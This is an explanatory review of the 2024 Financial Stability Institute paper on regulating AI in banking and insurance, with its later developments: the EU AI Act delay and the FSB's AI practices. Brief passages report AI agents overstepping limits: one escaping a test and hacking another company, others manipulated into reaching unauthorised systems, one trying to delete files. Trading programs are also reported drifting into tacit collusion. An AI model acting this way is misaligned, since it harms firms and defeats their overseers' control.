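# "Regulating AI in the financial sector" (2024) by Crisanto, Leuterio, Prenio and Yong

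## The paper and its findings on how banks and insurers use AI

*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2024) is a policy paper about how financial authorities should deal with the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by banks and insurers. Financial authorities are the public bodies that write and enforce rules to keep financial firms solvent and make them treat customers fairly. Most of these rules don't mention specific technologies. In recent years governments have added laws and guidelines on AI that apply to every industry, such as the EU AI Act, so a bank that uses AI to decide on loans may have to follow both sets of rules. The paper argues that existing financial rules already cover most of what the general AI rules require, and that authorities should clarify or strengthen the financial rules in six areas.

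The Financial Stability Institute (FSI) published the paper on 12 December 2024. The FSI helps authorities put international standards into practice. It is part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel-based organisation of central banks. Three of the authors, Juan Carlos Crisanto, Jermy Prenio and Jeffery Yong, worked at the BIS. The fourth, Cris Benson Leuterio, worked at the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, the central bank of the Philippines. The paper gives their views, which are not necessarily those of the BIS, and it is not binding.

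*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2024) updates *Humans keeping AI in check* (2021), for which Prenio and Yong compared policy documents on AI from financial authorities in nine jurisdictions and interviewed the EU's banking and insurance authorities, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority. The 2024 paper adds newer guidance, chiefly from Brazil, China, the EU, Qatar, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues drew on desk research, industry surveys and discussions with selected financial institutions to describe how banks and insurers use AI. This is a reasonable way to collect examples but a poor way to learn how common each use is, and they do not claim otherwise.

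### What counts as AI

Crisanto and colleagues start from the definition of AI used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and they see authorities converging on it. Under this definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can affect the physical or virtual world. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt once in use. The EU AI Act uses similar but not identical wording. Other jurisdictions have their own versions, most of which are not legally binding.

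The word "infers" makes the OECD definition of AI broad. Read literally, the definition covers the credit scorecards that lenders have used for decades. A statistician fits a regression to past loans, the regression yields weights for income, existing debt and other factors, and these weights are used to predict each new applicant's chance of default. A machine has therefore inferred from its input how to generate a prediction, and the prediction affects a decision. "Regulating AI in the financial sector" warns that broad definitions may include "basic" statistical models in this way. The definition that Prenio and Yong quoted in 2021 was even looser. It came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a separate body that coordinates financial authorities across 24 countries and jurisdictions, and it counted as AI any use of computational tools for tasks "traditionally requiring human sophistication".

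A bank that operates in several countries therefore cannot be sure which of its models are AI, and an authority cannot count them. If one bank reports its old regressions as AI and another does not, a survey will show a difference in their definitions rather than in their use of AI. This is the main reason Crisanto and colleagues want a shared international definition, which they call "an obvious first step" towards better data. They also favour technology-neutral regulation, meaning rules that require an outcome whatever technology a firm uses to reach it. Such rules do not need to define AI, but a shared definition is compatible with them if it is used for measurement and the rules for banks and insurers do not depend on it.

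### Chatbots, fraud detection and underwriting

The authors single out three uses. The most visible is the customer-support chatbot. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that 37% of the American population used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Bank of America counted 1.5 billion interactions with its chatbot, Erica, in the five years to June 2023, and the Chinese insurer Ping An reported that AI representatives handled about 870 million interactions in the first half of 2024, or 80% of its customer service queries. Simple chatbots answer questions about a product. More advanced ones track a customer's spending, and one at the Singaporean bank DBS can process a loan application and pay out the money.

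Banks also use AI to detect fraud and money laundering. Older systems apply fixed rules, such as flagging every transfer above a set amount. Criminals learn to stay below the limit, and the rules produce too many false alarms for investigators. A machine-learning system looks for departures from a customer's usual pattern, or for money that moves quickly through a chain of accounts. The paper cites figures from HSBC, whose tool finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as its previous system while raising 60% fewer alerts. If all suspicious activity is found through alerts, each alert now uncovers five to ten times as much of it on average.

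Underwriting, the third use, means deciding whether an applicant gets a loan or an insurance policy, and at what price. Lenders have long used machine learning to score applicants, value collateral and set interest rates. Some insurers appear to have gone further than banks, because so much of the information they work with is text. An underwriter who insures a ship has to read vessel records, inventories and shipping contracts from different sources, and software that extracts the relevant facts saves days.

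The HSBC figures come from the website of Google Cloud, which sells AI services to banks. The paper's example for the insurer ICICI Prudential also links to Google Cloud, its example for Barclays links to Microsoft, and its example for the Japanese insurer MS&AD links to Tractable, which supplied the tool. Suppliers do not publish case studies of failed projects. Headline figures can also make a tool look better than it is. According to an IBM case study, the Brazilian bank Bradesco's chatbot answers 283,000 questions a month with 95% accuracy, which leaves about 14,000 wrong answers a month. The figures may be accurate, but they show what a well-run project might achieve and are weak evidence about the typical bank. Crisanto and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, calling the data on AI use in finance "anecdotal at best".

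The paper's broader finding is better supported, since several surveys and the firms' own accounts agree that most uses of AI in 2024 served internal efficiency, such as summarising documents, sorting email and writing code. Few involved a firm's core business. The savings could still be large. JPMorgan Chase expected to process 230,000 customer-identity files in 2025, up from about 155,000 in 2022, with 20% fewer staff, or roughly 85% more files per employee.

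### Why firms held generative AI back

Generative AI produces new text, images or other content in response to a prompt. Most of it uses foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses. A bank can have such a model answer from the bank's own documents by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in those documents and passes them to the model along with the question.

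By late 2024 banks and insurers had widely tried generative AI with their own staff but mostly kept it away from customers. The authors give several reasons. A chatbot that recommends the wrong product exposes the firm to a claim of mis-selling. Regulators expect a firm to validate a model's results, which is hard for free-form text, and it was unclear who would be responsible for a wrong result. Firms also doubted that customers would trust the technology, and worried about relying too heavily on outside suppliers. Some firms banned generative AI altogether while they worked out controls, and others set up committees of senior managers to screen each proposed use.

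Insurers had found more uses than banks had for AI that reads and drafts text. "Regulating AI in the financial sector" suggests this is probably because insurance policies are contracts full of particular definitions and exclusions, and each commercial policy may be different. Banking products are more standard and come with more structured data.

The paper repeatedly discusses two weaknesses of generative AI, hallucination and anthropomorphism. Models hallucinate when they produce inaccurate or inappropriate answers, and the authors cite an estimated rate of between 1.4% and 4.2% for large language models. They link hallucination to the randomness in how the models generate text, which also makes the same question yield different answers on different days. Anthropomorphism occurs when users treat a model as though it had human qualities, come to believe that it thinks or feels, and so rely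 on it for things it cannot do. Voice and video make this more likely.

Anthropomorphism later became a problem for regulators themselves. The FSB's draft guidance of June 2026 recommended that financial institutions treat AI as "synthetic employees". Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB deleted that advice in October and instead told firms to recognise that AI agents "do not reason like humans".

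### Adoption since 2024

Better numbers now exist, at least for the United Kingdom, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey firms every two years. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms said they used AI, up from 58% in 2022, and another 10% planned to start within three years. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that the figure was 86% in the next survey, published on 26 October 2026. The firms that had planned to start seem to have done so ahead of schedule.

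The larger change concerns AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Crisanto and colleagues discussed them in a footnote. Two years later, 80% of the British respondents had deployed agents, though only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported these figures in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported. 凤凰网 also reports that JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI to decide trades on its own.

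The FSB defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and pursue complex goals independently, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). If only 2% of firms give their agents much autonomy, many of the agents in the British survey probably don't meet this definition. A global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance half a year earlier found a much lower figure for agents. More than 80% of its respondents were adopting AI to some degree, but 52% were experimenting with agents, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). Part of the gap must reflect different countries and dates, but nobody can tell how much reflects different ideas of what an agent is. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* raised the same problem about AI in general in 2024.

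The new surveys support the paper on one point. The Cambridge researchers found gains in efficiency but little change in firms' business models. Firms have adopted AI much faster than they have handed decisions over to it, and British firms still keep people in charge of the most important ones.

### The risks, and whether any of them are new

Supervisors of finance sort risks by who stands to be hurt, and Crisanto and colleagues follow the custom.

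Microprudential risks threaten individual firms. An insurer's model trained on old data may underprice policies after a new disease breaks out. A model may fit the quirks of its training data so closely that it fails on other data. Attackers may corrupt a model's training data or copy the model by querying it repeatedly. A bank that relies on a partner firm to bring in customers may run short of funds if the partner sends them elsewhere.

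Conduct risks affect customers. A firm might use AI to spot vulnerable people and overcharge them, or it might unfairly refuse some groups because its model was trained on biased data. Pricing programs that respond to one another's changes may also end up keeping prices high.

Macroprudential risks threaten the financial system as a whole. Many firms with similar models and data may buy and sell at the same time, deepening a crash, and a failure at one widely used supplier may affect them all. The last group of risks includes the market power of firms large enough to afford AI, leaks of personal data, and energy use.

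The paper's argument rests mainly on the claim, made in its conclusion, that AI may worsen existing risks but "currently does not appear to present new ones". From this, the authors infer that the need for separate, comprehensive AI rules in finance is doubtful.

The paper is inconsistent about whether AI brings fundamentally new risks. Its abstract on the BIS website states that there are none "apart from gen AI", and names hallucination and anthropomorphism as the exceptions. The conclusion makes no exception. The box on generative AI describes most risks as extensions of existing model risk and anthropomorphism as unique. It treats hallucination as an ordinary kind of model risk, the danger that a model is wrong or wrongly used. Three years earlier, Prenio and Yong had written that AI "also brings new risks" that supervisors must grapple with, though they thought most of the issues resembled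 those of traditional models.

The disagreement is partly about what "new" means. If a risk is new only when it fits no existing category, the claim in the conclusion is correct but also nearly impossible to refute, because "operational risk" and "model risk" are broad enough to cover almost any mishap. Supervisors need to know whether the controls that firms built for the old risks still work on the AI versions, and that has to be settled separately for each control.

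In many cases, existing rules already cover the risks of AI. Biased data and overfitting also affect plain regressions, human underwriters have prejudices too, and a bank that already tests its models for these faults doesn't need a second set of rules just because a model is now called AI. This is the strength of the paper's position. But some controls rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI. A validator can run a case through a conventional model once and know what the model will do with that case next time. Crisanto and colleagues point out that a generative model may give a different result from the same input, so one correct answer is much weaker evidence that the model is reliable. Controls on price collusion have a similar problem. 凤凰网 describes simulations at the Wharton School in which trading programs that never communicated drifted into something like price manipulation by reacting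 to each other's moves. Collusion is a familiar risk, but an investigator who looked for messages between these traders would find none.

AI agents make the claim even harder to defend. The FSB warned in June 2026 that agentic AI brings unique risks, according to FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment*, and its final guidance in October called for firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must stop and ask a person for approval. A scorecard needs no such trigger because it does nothing after producing a score. The word "currently" limits the claim to the time of writing, and a fair reading is that it described the AI of 2024 tolerably well in broad categories, but it only weakly supports the inference the paper draws from it.

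### Frontier AI and cyber risk

The discussion of cyber risk is the most dated part of the paper. In 2024 Crisanto and colleagues described AI as useful both to those who defend a bank's systems and to those who attack them. They cited a World Economic Forum survey in which most respondents expected generative AI to favour attackers over the following two years. But a footnote cited a 2024 UK Government report that had found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber security tasks.

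That finding was out of date in less than two years. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in software. Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, asked the company to brief the FSB's members, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Reuters lists this incident among the reasons for policymakers' concern.

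On 31 August the FSB published Bailey's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). Bailey named the effect on cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Such models may change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*) and so undermine confidence across the whole market. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey also observed many countries have no system for managing the release of advanced models. According to the FSB's (2026) summary, Bailey asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of models as a priority, and asked financial firms to make sure that they can respond to and recover from an attack and that their critical suppliers are resilient.

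"Regulating AI in the financial sector" lists cyber risk, but the entries under that heading describe dangers a firm takes on by using AI: more outside connections, poorly guarded training data, a stolen model. Its claim about new risks likewise covers only AI "when used by financial institutions". The danger in Bailey's letter comes from other people's AI, so even well-drafted rules on how banks use AI do not address it. It threatens a small bank that has never bought an AI tool as surely as it threatens JPMorgan Chase.

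The FSB's own June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposed 12 practices for firms that adopt AI. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB had not developed these to address frontier models either, though some would help. Basar (2026) reported in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that Bailey still included AI among the risks when he wrote to the G20 again in October, and that the FSB expected safe adoption to remain an important part of its agenda in 2027.

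## Comparing general AI laws with existing financial rules

Whether banks and insurers need their own AI rules depends on what general AI laws require and how much of that financial law already requires. General AI laws have multiplied quickly. Crisanto and colleagues cite a Stanford study in which 32 of 128 countries had enacted at least one AI-related bill by 2023. Financial authorities have done much less, and most respondents to an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024 had no plans for new rules on AI in finance.

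### Principles and legislation

"Regulating AI in the financial sector" sorts seven jurisdictions into two groups. Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States rely on non-binding principles and voluntary commitments, backed by technical standards and older laws, because they think it is too early for forceful regulation of a technology that is still changing. Brazil, China, the EU and Qatar have passed AI legislation or are preparing it, because they want to give firms clarity and to have legal powers against unlawful uses.

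This grouping was already approximate in December 2024. Of the four legislating jurisdictions, only the EU had a comprehensive AI statute in force. Brazil's Senate passed its bill two days before the paper came out, but it still needed the lower house's approval. The Chinese draft law the paper cites was a proposal by legal scholars, although binding rules on public generative AI services had applied in China since 2023. Qatar's text is a guideline from the central bank for the financial firms it licenses, so it is not a cross-sector law.

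The United States fits its group even less well. "Regulating AI in the financial sector" found that only Qatar's central bank and several US state insurance regulators had issued binding AI rules specifically for financial firms. Colorado also passed a law in May 2024 on the use of AI in important decisions about people, including decisions on loans and insurance, but later postponed its start. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Singapore's financial authority has since moved towards more specific guidance, and in November 2025 it proposed guidelines on how financial firms should manage AI risk. A bank would learn more from checking whom each document binds than from how the country is classified.

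### The EU AI Act and its delay

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four classes of risk, with more duties for systems that could do more harm to people's rights. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation. High-risk uses are legal but carry a long list of duties. Limited-risk uses mainly require disclosure. For example, a bank must tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. All other uses are minimal-risk and carry almost no duties.

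The Act classes two financial uses as high-risk: judging individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Loans to companies and car insurance are therefore outside the class, and the Act expressly exempts the detection of financial fraud. banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking* (2026) overstates the Act's reach by describing many applications such as credit scoring, fraud detection and anti-money-laundering work as high-risk.

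The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it and keep records. The provider must also make human oversight possible and meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cyber security. A deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer. The 2024 text also requires lenders and life and health insurers to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they first use it.

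Under the AI Act, people affected by a decision have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer, covering the part the AI system played and the main factors behind the decision. EU consumer credit law does much of the same for consumer loans. The 2023 directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets a borrower ask for an explanation and human review when a lender has assessed creditworthiness by automated means.

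The high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act separately lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU product-safety law. Credit scoring and insurance pricing are on the Act's list, so the earlier date applies to banks and insurers.

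The 2023 version of Brazil's bill, which the paper describes, resembles the EU Act but has three risk classes: excessive, high and other. Its high-risk uses include assessing how much debt a person can carry, credit ratings and biometric identification. Qatar's guideline instead classes a system as high-risk if it could seriously harm the firm's own operations or the financial system, and requires that the person overseeing it be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. A small lender's scoring model that unfairly refuses a few hundred people would therefore be high-risk in the EU but probably not in Qatar, while a trading system that could bankrupt the lender would be high-risk only in Qatar.

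### The common themes and the rules that cover them

Despite such differences, the general AI texts share a few themes, partly because they draw on the OECD's AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. In their 2021 paper, Prenio and Yong identified five themes: soundness, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. Newer texts name ethics less often and cover privacy, safety and security more.

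Crisanto and colleagues say that existing financial rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection already cover these themes. They do not specify which rules cover each theme, but their descriptions make this fairly easy to infer.

| Theme | What the general AI texts ask for | Financial rules that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Regular independent tests that a model works as intended | Model risk management |
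| Accountability | Clear roles, final responsibility with the board, records of changes, human intervention | Governance rules; rules on outside suppliers |
| Transparency | Managers who understand the model; customers who know that AI was used and why it decided as it did | Model risk management inside the firm; consumer protection for customers |
| Fairness | Outcomes that do not discriminate, and a process that customers can challenge | Consumer protection and anti-discrimination law |
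| Privacy and security | Lawful use of personal data, defences against attack, plans to restore service | Data protection, cyber security and operational resilience rules |

Existing financial rules match general AI laws well, but not completely. Some authorities' rules on model risk apply only to models used for regulatory purposes, such as calculating how much capital a bank must hold, so they may not cover a chatbot or a pricing model. Two newer themes, intellectual property and sustainability, have no obvious counterpart in the financial rules, apart from some duties to disclose climate-related information.

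Soundness can also serve different aims in AI laws and financial rules. Bank supervisors traditionally care about it because bad models lose money. "Regulating AI in the financial sector" observes that the AI texts treat it as a way to protect customers from harm caused by wrong decisions. Suppose a credit model is correct 90% of the time for most applicants but only 50% of the time for a minority who make up 1% of the total. Its overall accuracy is still 89.6%. A supervisor watching the bank's losses would hardly notice a fault that was immediately obvious to the minority. Fairness rules should catch it, but only if somebody measures the model's errors for that group.

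The themes also conflict with each other. More data and more parameters may make a model more accurate but harder to explain. Neither the AI texts nor the financial rules specify how much accuracy a lender should give up to make a model easier to explain.

### The argument against a separate rulebook

The paper's argument for technology-neutral regulation begins with its claim that AI brings financial firms no new risks. Its next step is that existing financial rules already cover the main themes of the general AI laws. A separate and comprehensive set of AI rules for finance is therefore hard to justify, all the more so because the technology keeps changing and has no settled definition. But the authors accept that AI makes some existing rules difficult to apply, and they name six areas where authorities may need to clarify their rules, revise them or write new ones:

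- **Governance:** who is responsible for an AI system at each stage of its life, and when a person must intervene.
- **Expertise and skills:** what a firm's board and staff need to know before the firm expands AI in its core business.
- **Model risk management:** what counts as an adequate explanation of a model, and whether the rules reach all of a firm's models.
- **Data governance and management:** whether existing rules on data quality, privacy and security are enough.
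- **New players and business arrangements:** whether the rules reach technology companies that lend, or that sell a bank's products under their own brand.
- **Third-party providers:** whether authorities should supervise the main suppliers of AI and cloud computing directly.

This is a long list of exceptions. A separate AI rulebook for banks would probably have chapters on governance, skills, models, data and suppliers. If all six areas needed new rules, the paper's position would differ from the one it rejects mostly in whether the rules sit in one document or six. The positions differ in substance only if short clarifications are enough in most areas, and the paper doesn't try to show that they are. Its wording is cautious throughout. For example, it says authorities "may want to assess" whether the data rules suffice.

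The second step of the argument is the weakest. A shared theme shows that two texts address the same concern, but it doesn't show that a rule written for one kind of model works on another. For instance, a requirement for human oversight is easy to find in the general AI laws and to match with governance rules in finance. Yet Crisanto and colleagues point out that a system which accepts loan applications automatically could be seen as contradicting this requirement, since the savings come from removing the person.

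They also concede that firms may be holding back billions in investment until they know what future rules will allow. This supports writing specific rules early, because under a broad principle a firm finds out only afterwards whether it complied. The later British surveys suggest that uncertainty did not stop firms from adopting AI, though it may help explain why so few let it act on its own. Specific rules don't guarantee certainty either, since EU banks spent two years preparing for a date that lawmakers moved in the last week.

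### What authorities have done since

In January 2026 the OECD came to much the same conclusion as the paper. Its members have appropriate regulations for AI in finance, according to the abstract of the OECD's *Supervision of artificial intelligence in finance*, but supervisors have difficulty interpreting and applying them. The evidence came from a survey of supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *AI in the Financial Sector*. Their general approval of the rules is weak evidence, because they have some reason to think well of what they enforce. They gave stronger evidence when they admitted that many of their inspection methods assume a system that gives the same output every time, and that they often understand a firm's AI less well than the firm or its supplier does.

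*Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, a post on the OECD's AI site, describes AI Live Testing, a programme in which firms work with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority as they put AI systems into use. The authority reviews each firm's tests but does not run its own. One problem that came up is that an AI agent can take so many paths to its goal that nobody can test all the relevant ones beforehand. Firms tend to fall back on human control, which the post calls a limited way to verify everything an agent might do. Better guidance can help firms choose which tests to run, but testing agents before release would still not be enough.

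Crisanto et al. (2024) thought that the EU's banking and insurance authorities might issue specific AI rules, but neither has done so. In August 2025, the insurance authority, EIOPA (2025), published an opinion that explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI, including its rules on data, record-keeping, fairness and human oversight. The opinion sets no new requirements, and it leaves out every system that the AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk, "to avoid regulatory complexities". It therefore covers AI that handles claims or prices car insurance, but not AI that prices life and health insurance, the use for which Crisanto et al. thought clarification most likely.

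The European Banking Authority (EBA) examined the high-risk case by comparing the AI Act with banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring. It published a factsheet on the results in November 2025. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, the EBA also told the European Commission that financial law already addresses key requirements of the Act. Both findings support the paper, but the first is weaker evidence than it sounds because two laws can be consistent and still make a bank document the same model twice.

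The European Central Bank has looked at what banks do in practice. Linklaters reports that it found only a few examples of firms that apply data management standards effectively and adapt them to AI models. Data is one of the themes that existing rules supposedly cover, so the finding shows that one can't tell much about banks' practice from the existence of a rule. It doesn't prove that the rules are wrong, since the banks may not be following them. The central bank plans to follow up on data quality through its existing work on risk data.

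The closest thing to a common international text is the set of 12 practices that the Financial Stability Board published in final form on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026) lists them. Four concern the whole firm: strategy and oversight, clear responsibilities, the inclusion of AI in existing risk management, and regular review as the technology changes. The other eight apply to each use of AI throughout its life and cover risk assessment, model choice, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and suppliers. One case study illustrates the Board's concern about AI agents. During tests at a large life insurer, agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one tried to delete data files.

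The practices are voluntary, and the FSB called its June draft a "menu" and not an international standard, but they cover most of the six areas in the 2024 paper. They omit the supervision of new kinds of lender and direct oversight of suppliers, because the FSB wrote them for firms, and firms cannot decide whom an authority supervises. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises firms to measure themselves against the draft. If supervisors start asking banks why they depart from the practices, the voluntary list will become close to a binding AI rulebook.

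### Duplicate rules and missing ones

The industry mostly agrees with the paper. The International Regulatory Strategy Group, a British industry body, argues in *AI in financial services* (2026) that AI largely amplifies existing risks and that supervision should build on existing technology-neutral rules. A contribution to Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU Financial Sector* (2026) argues against "another layer" of AI legislation for finance for now, and expresses hope that the EU will reduce duplication across its AI, cyber and data rules. The complaint is reasonable, because a European bank that scores borrowers with AI has to satisfy banking law, consumer credit law, data protection law and, from December 2027, the AI Act. Each law can require separate records about the same model, and preparing them takes staff time away from testing it.

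Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has shown how to avoid some of this. According to PayTechLaw, its guidance treats AI systems as information technology under the EU's existing law on digital resilience. A bank can then add AI to the inventory and controls it already has.

The case for AI-specific rules is strongest where there is no existing control to extend. For example, a bank cannot test an agent exhaustively, so it needs limits on what the agent may do, and the main international text on such limits is currently voluntary. Technology-neutral rules also depend heavily on the judgement of supervisors, who admit that they know less about AI than the firms do. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that financial firms are adopting AI at more than twice the rate of regulators, as PYMNTS (2026) reports. This gap is consistent with the supervisors' admission, although a regulator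 can understand AI without using it. A specific rule, such as a list of actions that an agent may never take without approval, relies less on supervisors' knowledge and judgement.

The AI Act partly avoids duplicating existing financial rules. It requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, but accepts a bank's compliance with EU financial rules on internal governance as meeting most of that requirement. The exceptions are managing the risks of the AI system itself, monitoring it after release and reporting serious incidents, where EU lawmakers did not think the existing financial rules were enough.

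## Supervising AI that decides on loans and insurance

It is easier to judge whether short clarifications of the existing rules are enough by looking at a single model than by looking at AI in general. Crisanto and colleagues use underwriting as their test case because it is central to lending and insurance and because the EU AI Act classes much of it as high-risk. Suppose a bank trains a machine-learning model on its past loans. The model takes an applicant's income, debts, credit history and employment record and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 0.50. The example is invented, but the checks the bank faces come from the 2024 paper.

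### Who answers for the model

The model's owner is responsible for how the bank develops and uses it. Developers build, test and document it, and its users are the loan officers who rely on the score. The board and senior management are accountable for all of them. Scorecards on paper involved much the same roles, which supports the view that the necessary governance rules already exist. "Regulating AI in the financial sector" therefore makes a modest first recommendation, which is to allocate these roles clearly from design to deployment and possibly to set rules on when a person must intervene.

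Human intervention is the harder part. AI guidance includes both a "human in the loop", who takes part in the decision itself, and a "human on the loop", who, according to Crisanto and colleagues, intervenes during the model's design and in later reviews. Both cost money, and the first can cost as much as the model saves. If 10,000 people apply to the invented bank each month and a loan officer needs 15 minutes for each application, reviewing them all takes 2,500 hours and the bank saves nothing. If officers review only the 2,000 applications that the model refuses, the work falls to 500 hours, but nobody checks the approvals, and a borrower who gets a loan she can't repay is also harmed. Having officers glance at every application for one minute would cut the hours by 93%, but the human review would be only nominal.

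Crisanto and colleagues leave this conflict unresolved. A rule that only requires human oversight permits all three arrangements. To be useful, it would have to state which decisions a person reviews and ensure that the person has enough time and authority to overrule the score. EU law already provides part of the answer. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper for the FSI, cites the data protection rule that gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them.

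The second recommendation is that authorities clarify what expertise they expect of firms that plan to expand their use of AI in their core business. Directors need to know enough to challenge decisions based on a model, and staff enough to build, run and independently check it. The expertise expected depends on the use, so a firm doesn't have to hire data scientists to understand a language model that does low-risk work.

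A director has to challenge a model without following its calculations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once, and a large model has thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. But a director can ask how often the model is wrong and for whom, how well a simpler one would have done, and who can switch it off. An authority would help boards more by putting questions like these in its guidance than by asking for "sufficient" expertise.

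### Data and validation

The bank has to document the data it used to train the model so that it can explain a refusal and judge whether extra evidence from an applicant, such as proof of a new job, is relevant to the score.

The data may also be biased even if nobody at the bank is prejudiced. Crisanto and colleagues use three types of bias from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), all of which could affect the invented bank. If the bank used to lend little in some districts, its records carry that systemic bias into the model. Statistical bias arises because the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, and they are not typical of all applicants. Human-cognitive bias affects the loan officer, who may trust a score of 0.47 because it looks precise.

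A bank's model can still discriminate after ethnicity is deleted from the data, since a postcode may carry much of the same information. The bank has to compare results across groups, which may require knowing each applicant's group. Privacy law restricts such data, and the EU AI Act sets strict conditions for using it to find and correct bias. Under 2024 guidelines from New York's financial regulator, insurers may not use AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can show that it doesn't discriminate unfairly or unlawfully. The guidelines include steps and measures for showing this.

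New York's approach is much more specific than the paper's recommendation on data. Crisanto and colleagues suggest that authorities can survey what firms do and promote the better practices, as well as check whether the existing rules are enough.

Next, people who did not build the model validate it. They compare its predictions with what borrowers later did and judge whether its logic makes sense. With a regression, a validator can read the weight on debt and see that more debt lowers the score, but a deep neural network has no such weight and may have more parameters than there are loans in the training data. Its results can also be accurate but look odd. Dutch supervisors have observed that this may conflict with the capital rules, which require a model's results to be "plausible and intuitive". If the model retrains itself on new data, it is unclear how much it can change before the bank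 needs to validate it again.

Guidelines on model risk also tend to set stricter requirements for riskier models, and they treat complexity as part of a model's risk. They therefore require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark. The researchers found such guidelines in only five countries: Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

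Crisanto and colleagues suggest that an authority with general guidelines on model risk define the basic concepts and describe what makes a good explanation technique. They suggest that an authority consider new guidelines for every type of model if its current ones cover only models that set regulatory capital, or if it has only general rules on risk.

### How a bank explains a score

Even the FSI has had difficulty defining explainability and interpretability consistently. In 2024 Crisanto and colleagues followed NIST, for which explainability means how a system reached a decision and interpretability means why. In 2025 Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, two of whom had also written the earlier paper, reversed the terms, using explainability for why a model produced an output and interpretability for how its inner workings did so. They acknowledged in a footnote that NIST takes the opposite view.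 The later usage suits complex models better, because a bank can often give reasons for an output even when nobody can follow the calculation. But a bank whose supervisor demands an "explainable" model would need to ask which definition the supervisor is using.

Some models are simple enough to interpret directly. In a small decision tree, for example, anyone can follow the questions that lead to a refusal. For more complex models, banks use techniques that produce an explanation after the model has made its decision.

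A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one. The bank could train a small decision tree to predict which applicants the complex model will refuse, and read the tree's rules. A surrogate can also explain the decision on a single applicant. A technique called LIME makes slightly altered copies of her application, runs the complex model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. But an imitation is never perfect. If the tree agrees with the model on 95 applicants out of 100, then for the other five it explains a decision the bank did not make.

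Shapley values divide a score among the facts that produced it. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For simplicity, suppose that income and debt are the invented model's only inputs and that the average score is 0.70. One applicant scores 0.40, and the bank refuses her. The bank then calculates the average score the model would give her based on only part of her application. The result is 0.60 with only her income and 0.52 with only her debt. Each fact's contribution depends on which is added first, so the method averages over both orders.

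| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Debt first, then income | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.30 |

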